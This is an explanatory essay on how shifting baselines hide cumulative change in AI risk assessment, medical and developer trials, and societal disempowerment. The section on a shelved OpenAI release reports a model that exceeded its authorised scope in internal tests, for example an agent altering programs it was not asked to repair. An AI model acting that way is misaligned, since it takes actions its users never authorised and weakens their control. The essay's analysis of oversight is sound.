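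Anthropic required a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky areas or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it, so both better training methods and bigger computers can raise it. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no way to measure the improvement itself. The executive in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

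The choice of baseline makes a large difference even in a short series of models. Suppose a company must do a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It fully assesses model A and then releases four more models a month apart, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Effective compute (A = 1) | Increase over the last model | Increase over the last fully assessed model |
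|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 times, no assessment | 1.8 times, no assessment |
| C | 3.2 | 1.8 times, no assessment | 3.2 times, no assessment |
| D | 5.8 | 1.8 times, no assessment | 5.8 times, full assessment |
| E | 10.5 | 1.8 times, no assessment | 1.8 times, no assessment |

If the company compares each model only with the last, it releases E with more than ten times A's effective compute, and nobody has fully assessed a model since A. Under Anthropic's rule, D would need a full assessment. If each step were just short of fourfold, E could have nearly 256 times A's effective compute.

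E still doesn't need a full assessment under Anthropic's rule, because D has become the new baseline. If models become dangerous at 8 on this scale, E is dangerous even though D was not. The assessment of D therefore has to leave a margin for later increases in compute. After D passes, effective compute could rise to just under 23 before a fourfold increase required another assessment, so passing D at 5.8 is safe only if models become dangerous at about 23 or higher, or if the six-month limit requires another assessment first.

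Anthropic partly accounted for this. Its assessors had to forecast, informally, how much a model's results might improve before the next round through further training and better techniques. If a model fell just below a threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, but it did not have to. A forecast that was too low could have let a model like E through.

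The count of accumulated change restarts after each full assessment, as it does when the FDA clears an updated device. But Anthropic's comprehensive assessment compared a model with fixed descriptions of dangerous abilities rather than with an earlier version. A company could go through many such assessments without losing track of the total change, as long as it didn't change those descriptions and its tests could still measure how close a model was to meeting them.

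The six-month trigger is cruder than the effective-compute trigger, but it still works even if the automated tests have become so easy that they can't measure a fourfold improvement. When development speeds up, though, a great deal of progress can happen in six months.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might meet the EU's code, combines several triggers for testing. The imaginary company runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or gives more staff access to the model. It also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. METR doesn't present the document as a recommendation, but combining triggers has a clear advantage over using only one, since a new tool can make a model more dangerous without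 an increase in effective compute.

### Which models can serve as a reference in Europe

The EU's code of practice also uses relative assessment. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's large-scale risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The signatory can skip some of its duties under the code if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

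Avoiding repeated work was a popular aim. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the AI company Hugging Face welcomed the effort to spare developers duplicate assessments of models derived from others. A slightly cheaper version of an existing model probably doesn't need another month of outside testing.

To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the safety chapter came out, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
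- The company using it as a reference knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Under the code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models. It also counts as knowing enough about another developer's model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will therefore rarely qualify, so this provision is much narrower than the competitor clauses in some companies' frameworks. An open-weight model might qualify if its developer has published enough about it.

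The first condition lets older models serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment, much as medical devices sold before May 1976 could serve as the first predicates in American law. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. To use such a model as a reference, the company must still know enough about it and have no reason to think it unsafe, but nobody has to have tested it in the way the code now requires.

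The new model has to pass a separate comparison with the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If noisy measurements or missing information about the reference model leave the company unsure, it has to allow a wide safety margin.

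These conditions are hard for a typical new flagship to meet. Companies usually release a successor because it can do more, and a model that can do much more fails the benchmark condition. The provision suits smaller or cheaper models better. However, the code lets companies disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and these could add up across successive models.

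Under the code, if a model passes for a particular risk, the company doesn't have to let outside evaluators test it for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update otherwise required for its most capable models, and it doesn't have to publish a summary. The company still has to carry out its own assessment and explain to the AI Office why both the reference model and the new one meet the conditions.

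### Can one comparison rest on another?

Suppose model A passed the full assessment with outside testers, and model B then qualified by comparison with A. The developer now wants to use B as the reference for C, C for D, and D for E. If A scores 60 on a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge and each successor scores one point more, every step might count as minor, even though E, at 64, might be too far from A to qualify by direct comparison.

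The code doesn't expressly allow or forbid such a chain. B wasn't on the market before the chapter came out, so it can serve as a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Whether it has depends on how one reads the exemptions.

A company could argue that B has completed the full process, which the code requires of every model before release. Outside testing is part of that process, but B was exempt from outside testing, so it has done everything the code required. On this reading, C can rely on B, and outsiders might test none of the four models after A. If the first model in the chain dates from before July 2025, outsiders might not have tested it under the code either.

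Another passage, however, suggests that B can't be a reference model. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or to treat the model that relied on it like any other, which includes "completing all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. B, which had such exemptions, has therefore presumably not completed the full process. C, D and E would then all have to be compared with A or another fully assessed model.

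The stricter reading seems better. Under the code's terms, signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a chain of lightly tested models would work against that. But a company under pressure to release a model could reasonably argue for the looser reading, and the Commission could clarify which reading is correct with a sentence of guidance.

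Under the looser reading, the six-month rule could also take effect slowly. If regulators found that A was unsafe, B would have up to six months to find another reference or complete the missing work. Because C depends on B rather than directly on A, C might get another six months if B lost its own status only at the end of that period, and a model at the end of the chain could stay on the market for two years before anyone finished the missing work. The AI Office could act sooner if it had reasonable grounds to think the later models' risks were unacceptable too, since a model then loses its status as a reference.

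Good records would make a hidden chain easier to find. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office if it asks. An official who doubted E could ask for A's results and compare the two directly, if the tests were still comparable.

Another baseline could move even if every company followed the stricter reading. The AI Act ties large-scale risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under the safety rules, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced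 models, for example by updating the threshold. This would spare a small office from supervising hundreds of ordinary models, but a model that needed a full assessment in 2025 might need none a few years later, even though it was just as dangerous.

### From "very low" to "low"

Verbal ratings make it hard to track risk from one model to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. The August Risk Report made its own change to "low" for high-stakes settings, and in September Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as "low" for Opus 5.5.

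Whether the risk rose with Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the comparison. Its rating was one step higher than Opus 5's but the same as the one in the August report. That report covered the company's models together, so its rating isn't quite comparable with a rating for one model. But it suggests that Opus 5.5 may have been rated higher than Opus 5 because Anthropic had become more worried about models in general, rather than because the new model was riskier. If so, July's "very low" rating might have been too optimistic.

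A company could separate the two explanations by rating the old model again whenever it rates a new one. If it now rated both models "low", the evidence or the judgement would have changed. If it rated only the new model "low", readers would have better reason to think the new model itself was riskier.

Verbal ratings also rank risks without showing how far apart they are. If "very low" covers risk scores below 10 and "low" covers scores from 10 to 50, a company would rate four successive models that score 2, 9, 11 and 48 as "very low", "very low", "low" and "low". Readers would notice only the increase from 9 to 11, the smallest of the three, and would miss the increase from 11 to 48.

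Test scores would help, but only if the tests hadn't become too easy, as Anthropic's best tests of automated research had. When an old model scores 98 out of 100 and a new one scores 99, the comparison shows almost no change, even if the new model could do twice as much on harder tasks. A developer that relies on comparison with its last model will be reassured by a test that is no longer informative. It needs harder tests, and it should run them on the older models too, so that it has earlier scores to compare with the new ones.

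Such tests were often originally meant to show that a model was nowhere near a dangerous threshold. A low score could show that, but a nearly perfect one can't, even if the previous model also got one. The developer has to say what else persuades it that the threshold is still some way off.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

Developers sometimes do more than compare a new model with the last one. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. For example, an AI agent with permission to repair one program shouldn't change others just because doing so seems useful.

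The developer reportedly shelved the new model because it fell short of a standard of conduct, which a model can do even if it behaves better than its predecessor. The version number suggests a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, the kind of release for which developers are most tempted to make only a quick comparison with the previous model.

Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 4% of tasks and the new one in 3%. A company that asks only whether the new model is worse will release it, while a company that allows at most 1% will not. But the old model also fails the 1% standard and is still on the market, so if the second company only holds back the new one, its customers will keep using the model that misbehaves more often. A fixed standard therefore has to apply to models already in use as well as to new ones, though withdrawing a product that people depend on is much harder than postponing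 a new one.

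## When earlier AI use changes the comparison group

A developer can run a trial in which some people use a new model and others use no AI, instead of comparing the new model with an old one. Earlier models may still affect this baseline. Although the group without AI works unaided during the trial, its members may already have lost a skill by relying on AI or learned one from it. Eventually, researchers may struggle to find anyone willing to work without AI.

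Suppose a hospital's doctors find growths in 30% of patients when working unaided and in 32% when using a new AI tool. The hospital adopts the tool and repeats the trial a year later. The table shows four possible results.

| When the trial takes place | Unaided | With the tool | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| A year later, if unaided skill has fallen | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
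| A year later, if the doctors have got worse both with and without the tool | 22% | 28% | 6 points |
| A year later, if unaided skill has risen | 31% | 32% | 1 point |

If the doctors' unaided detection rate falls to 24%, the tool looks four times as useful, although doctors using it find no more growths than before. If the doctors get worse both with and without the tool, the trial still shows a gain of 6 points, even though they now find fewer growths than they did before the hospital bought the tool.

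Choosing at random who uses the tool makes the two groups similar to each other, but it can't make either group similar to doctors who have never used AI.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others.

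*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI tool arrived with those from the three months after. The comparison left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

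Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies on days without the tool, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and in 25.3% of 734 on days with it. So the tool looks about 3 points better than unaided work in the same months, but about 3 points worse than unaided work before it arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but a hospital with only the later data could not make the second comparison.

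Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have had the same problem. They cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, and they doubt that the unaided colonoscopies in such trials represented standard care. If using AI had already made the doctors less attentive when working without it, part of the gain came from a weaker comparison group. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, which would require knowing how well the doctors in those trials had performed before they first used AI.

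It is also uncertain whether AI caused the fall in Poland. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

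The workload also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. If busier doctors were less thorough, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The comparison within the second period would then be fairer, because the doctors were equally busy on days with and without the tool. If reliance on AI caused the fall, that comparison overstates the tool's benefit. We can't tell which happened from the detection rates alone.

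The number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

### Taking the tool away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, using data that a national registry already collected.

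| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before AI use to after it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Polish result. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a trial that alternates days with and without AI would underestimate what doctors can do unaided, and a break from AI before the unaided phase would give a better comparison.

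The Norwegian trial has its own weakness, because learning from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were on average about 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first. Some of them also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14.

Earlier use of AI can also improve unaided skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter, but if the effect is real, a trial that used AI-trained doctors as its unaided group would make the tool look less useful than it is.

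### Developers who don't want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The researchers paid 16 experienced software developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on projects the developers already worked on. After the developers listed the tasks, the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

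The baseline in this comparison already involved some exposure to AI. Of the developers, 93% had used language models before, and the rules for tasks without AI still allowed search engines that sometimes use AI. The comparison was possible because the developers were still willing to do about half their tasks without AI tools.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. However, METR (2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

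The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helps, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are the ones people expect AI to help most.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%, but if she doesn't submit those 40 tasks to the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that developers submit.

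METR says the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing data and arrived at a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the result illustrates how much the missing data could matter rather than giving a best guess.

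Enthusiasm for AI kept some developers away from the study, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some off too. METR could raise the pay again, but other problems would remain. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks because of AI, and there is no earlier time to compare for tasks they attempt only because AI exists. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

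A weakened comparison group may have made AI look more useful in the Polish hospitals, while missing participants and tasks probably made it look less useful in METR's trial. Researchers therefore can't correct for earlier AI use by always adjusting the result in the same direction.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers also need a comparison group without AI when they measure how much AI could help novices make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people).

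The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The only instruction they received was safety training and the goal of each task. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed it, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with language models did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers afterwards devised a model combining all the tasks, and estimated from it that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

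The trial suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. With far fewer successes than that, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. A reader who knows only the 5.2% and 6.6% success rates might conclude that AI gave no help, but the data don't support that conclusion.

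Hong and colleagues protected their comparison group much more strictly than METR had. The internet-only group could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked known AI tools, including the AI-written summaries above search results. Participants could read forums but couldn't post questions, and they had no access to email or messaging. They weren't allowed to study the tasks at home.

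In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI anyway, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Such lapses reduce the measured benefit. If a share $c$ of the comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits from it as much as everyone in the other group, a true gain of $G$ points will appear as

$$(1-c)\,G.$$

With 4 of the 76 people cheating, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 19. If half the group cheated, it would appear as 10. The cheating that people admitted to could have biased the trial's results only slightly, and leaving out those four participants didn't change its conclusions.

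The firewalls couldn't undo what participants had learned from AI before the trial. Everyone also received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. This probably taught the internet-only group little about growing cells, but it meant they had some familiarity with AI. Within that group, people with more experience of language models did somewhat better at growing cells, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and those people may simply be more interested in technology.

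The participants also had a different internet from that of 2021, the year OpenAI uses for its biological threshold. Theirs included four more years of videos and papers, and presumably some pages written by AI. But they had less help than a novice in 2021 in one respect, because they couldn't email an expert or ask a question on a forum. Hong and colleagues had good reason to ban both, since whoever replied could have done most of the thinking or pasted in a chatbot's answer. Their result therefore measures what AI adds for people working alone with the web of 2025, and the gain over OpenAI's baseline might be larger or smaller.

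### Keeping a comparison for later

The most reliable method is to measure unaided performance before people adopt AI, as the Norwegian researchers did. They could use each doctor's earlier results as the baseline, so they didn't have to find similar doctors who had never used AI. However, someone has to plan these measurements before adoption and pay for them, even though their value may not be clear for years. The laboratory trial took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time.

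Its 2025 results for the internet-only group can serve as a baseline for later researchers, who could give the same tasks to people with newer models. This would work better for growing cells, where 55.3% of the group succeeded, than for the full sequence. Only 5 of 76 people completed the sequence, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

Old results also become less comparable as other conditions change, a problem shared by drug trials that rely on an old placebo group. One remedy is to introduce AI in different places at different times, in random order. Suppose detection without AI falls from 28% to 22% at hospitals that have adopted a tool, and from 28% to 25% at hospitals still waiting for it. Something other than the tool probably accounts for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The Polish study had no waiting hospitals, which might have shown whether a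 heavier workload caused the drop in detection. This method stops working once every hospital has the tool.

Researchers could keep one group without AI for longer, but if AI finds more cancers, doing so raises the same ethical objection as giving patients a placebo instead of a proven drug. In Poland it was ethically acceptable to examine patients with or without AI because both were part of routine care. That justification weakens if AI becomes standard. The case for a group without AI is therefore strongest early on, when nobody knows whether the tool helps.

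Having software developers write code by hand for a month poses little risk to patients, but developers may refuse, or do it so grudgingly that their work doesn't show how they worked before AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules on AI use. But even more developers might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

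Another of METR's options is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that researchers can reuse the tasks and the completion times without AI for years. But later models may have been trained on these tasks or very similar ones. Becker and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study in which developers wrote a simple web server, a task many programmers had done before. Researchers can keep new tasks secret, but then outsiders can't easily check them.

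Existing records are cheaper. The Norwegian registry and the public histories of software projects show what people produced before they had AI, although nobody collected them for this purpose. They are more informative about what people did than about how long it took or how hard they found it. People's memories are less reliable than these records. After METR's first trial, the developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. If people can misjudge work they've just finished, they probably can't reliably recall how fast they were several years ago, especially if they are also subject to the personal amnesia that affects memories of wildlife.

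### When today's conditions are the right comparison

For some decisions, a comparison group unaffected by earlier AI use would give the wrong answer. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if its AI tool broke down tomorrow needs to know how well its doctors work without it now. If the Polish figures are right, the doctors' unaided rate is 22.4%, and the 28.4% they achieved before they had the tool would be falsely reassuring.

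The same is true at first if a hospital is thinking of giving up the tool for good. But if skills return after a break, as the Norwegian results suggest they might, the older figure becomes more relevant after some months. A hospital that has never used AI should look at the older figure from the start, because its doctors are like the Polish doctors before the tool arrived.

A software company deciding whether to replace its AI assistant may not need an unaided comparison group. If its developers won't work without AI, the useful comparison is between the new assistant and the current one. That comparison can't show whether AI has made the company more productive since 2022, but the company may not need to know that to choose an assistant.

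Even if doctors will always have AI, their unaided skill matters because they have to be able to spot a growth that the AI has missed. A hospital can find out whether they still can only by testing them without it. According to one reaction to the Polish study that the Science Media Centre collected, a biased tool could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. The same reaction includes the argument that losing unaided skill doesn't matter if doctors find more cancer with AI ("who cares if more cancer is identified"), but the doctors in Poland didn't find more with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier.

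## Gradual loss of human influence across society

Doctors who can no longer spot what an AI tool has missed have lost a skill and some control over the diagnosis. If the same happened in government offices, companies, courts and armies, people could end up with little say in how their society runs, and nobody could point to a single release that caused it. This is the largest cumulative loss that checking one release at a time might miss.

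### Collapse after many small disruptions

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most writers who worry about such risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal and takes the resources people need to live. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

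Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights have each done damage that looked survivable. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments preoccupied with trouble at home fail to cooperate and slide into war.

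Suppose a society can absorb any shock of up to 10 points, and each disruption lowers that limit by half a point. After twelve disruptions the limit is 4, so a shock of 5 points, which the society would once have survived, would bring it down. Someone who assessed each disruption separately would have measured its damage but could easily have overlooked the falling limit.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, and treats the search for early warning signs as an open problem.

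### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without a final shock. It argues that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and avoid enraging them. Companies need workers, whose wages give other companies a reason to make what workers want. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century.

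Every time an institution replaces people with AI, it depends on people a little less. A company may do so because its rivals have, and a government because it fears falling behind other countries. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and has more reason to please them. Those companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more people. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

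The closest existing evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can become less answerable to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The strength of a country's institutions when its government starts to depend less on its citizens' taxes may matter a great deal.

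Some remedies could make the loss of influence worse. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer relies on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their relative influence, from an extreme one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The milder one would be harder to notice because the economy would be growing.

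The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an earlier version of this account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the things people actually want, such as less crime. As AI systems got better at pursuing measurable goals, human reasoning would have less and less effect on where society was heading. People would really get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

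### A housing office in four stages

In this invented example, an office with 40 officials decides 10,000 applications a year for emergency housing payments. It introduces AI in four stages over a decade.

| Stage | What the AI system does | Wrong decisions | Check on the system | Cases decided by a person | Officials able to decide a case unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 8% | None needed | 10,000 | 40 |
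| 1 | Drafts letters | 8% | Pass | 10,000 | 40 |
| 2 | Recommends an outcome | 6% | Pass | 10,000 on paper | 30 |
| 3 | Decides routine cases | 5% | Pass | 2,000 | 12 |
| 4 | Decides all cases, with a right of appeal to an official | 4% | Pass | 300 | 3 |

At the first stage, reviewers check whether the system's letters are accurate and keep personal details private. At the second, they compare its recommendations with the judgements of experienced officials, and at the third, its error rate with that of the officials it will replace. By the fourth, they compare it with the system already in use. It passes every time, and deserves to, because wrong decisions fall from 800 a year to 400.

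The changes in the last two columns aren't even small. The checks miss them because the checks measure the AI system, and these changes are in the office that uses it. The office might also move from the third stage to the fourth without installing a new model, just by no longer sending difficult cases to officials. There would then be no release to check.

If a minister wants to cut payments by a tenth without changing the law, at the start she needs 40 officials to turn away people who they think qualify. Some may refuse, and one may tell a journalist. At the fourth stage, a technician can make the cut by changing a setting. The office has lost its officials' power to refuse, which is the kind of human discretion that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps states responsive to the people they govern.

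Officials can also use their discretion to help friends or reject applicants they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and better services. The office has given up a safeguard that does little good in ordinary years and may do some harm. The safeguard's value depends on how likely it is that someone will one day abuse the office, which no one can estimate by testing the AI system.

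### What to track, and who could track it

The office should track how far people can still change its decisions, compared with the year before it first used AI. The number of cases that people decide is a start, but it can mislead at the second stage, where an official signs every decision. If officials reject 15% of the system's recommendations in the first month and 1% two years later, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading the files.

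The office could test how much influence the officials still have by slipping in 100 test files with wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. If they catch 80 in the first month but only 20 two years later, they have lost most of their influence, even though they still sign everything. It could also have a few officials decide cases without the system for a week, to see whether they still can.

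An AI developer is badly placed to do any of this because it may supply the same model to thousands of offices and doesn't know who makes the final decisions in each. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, where society adopts AI. Each office has its own files, but would probably prefer to publish its falling error rate. A national audit office or an ombudsman has less reason to make the office look good and often has the legal power to see its records.

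Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Statistical offices could publish such figures every year, starting before AI takes over much of the work.

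### What a survey of AI use can and can't show

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. When it first asked, in September 2023, 3.7% said yes. The think tank EIG reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. By November 2025, it had jumped to 17.3%.

The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", but now it asks about AI in any business function, including writing advertisements or doing the accounts. The new wording probably gives a truer picture of how firms use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, under the new wording, the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

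Anyone who joins the two series without noticing the break, and takes the top of that range as the latest figure, will conclude that AI use rose more than fivefold, from 3.7% to 20%. Reported use rose 6.3 points under the old question and 2.7 under the new one. The other 7.3 points appeared in the two months when the wording changed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure grew by 3.9 points in its last year. Two months at that pace would have added about 0.7 points, and nearly all the rest of the 7.3 came from the change in wording.

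A better estimate multiplies the growth within each series:

$$\frac{10}{3.7}\times\frac{20}{17.3}\approx 3.1.$$

AI use therefore grew to roughly 3.1 times its original level, assuming answers to both questions would have grown at the same rate. That assumption may be wrong. Allen found that the jump at the break was 47% in professional services but 159% in manufacturing, perhaps because many manufacturers used AI in their offices before using it in production. Applying the national jump of 73% to every sector would put manufacturing at about 8% on the new question, when the true figure was about 12%.

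The break can also hide change. An analyst who uses only the new series sees a rise from about 17% to at most 20% and may treat 17% as the normal starting point, although it already includes several years of growth. Poleg, a commentator who charts the figures, sensibly shows both series with a visible gap between them. A statistical office that changes a question can do better by putting each version to a random half of the firms for a while. The Census survey gets about 20,000 responses a round, so one round would be enough to measure the effect of the new wording to within about one percentage point, before allowing for the survey's weighting.

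Different surveys disagree by much more than that. Allen compares three from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. He thinks much of the difference arises because most firms are small, while large firms employ more people and use AI more. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's data by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting therefore seems to account for about 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. The rest must come from things like question wording and who answers. Someone who switched surveys could therefore report a large change in AI use when there had been none.

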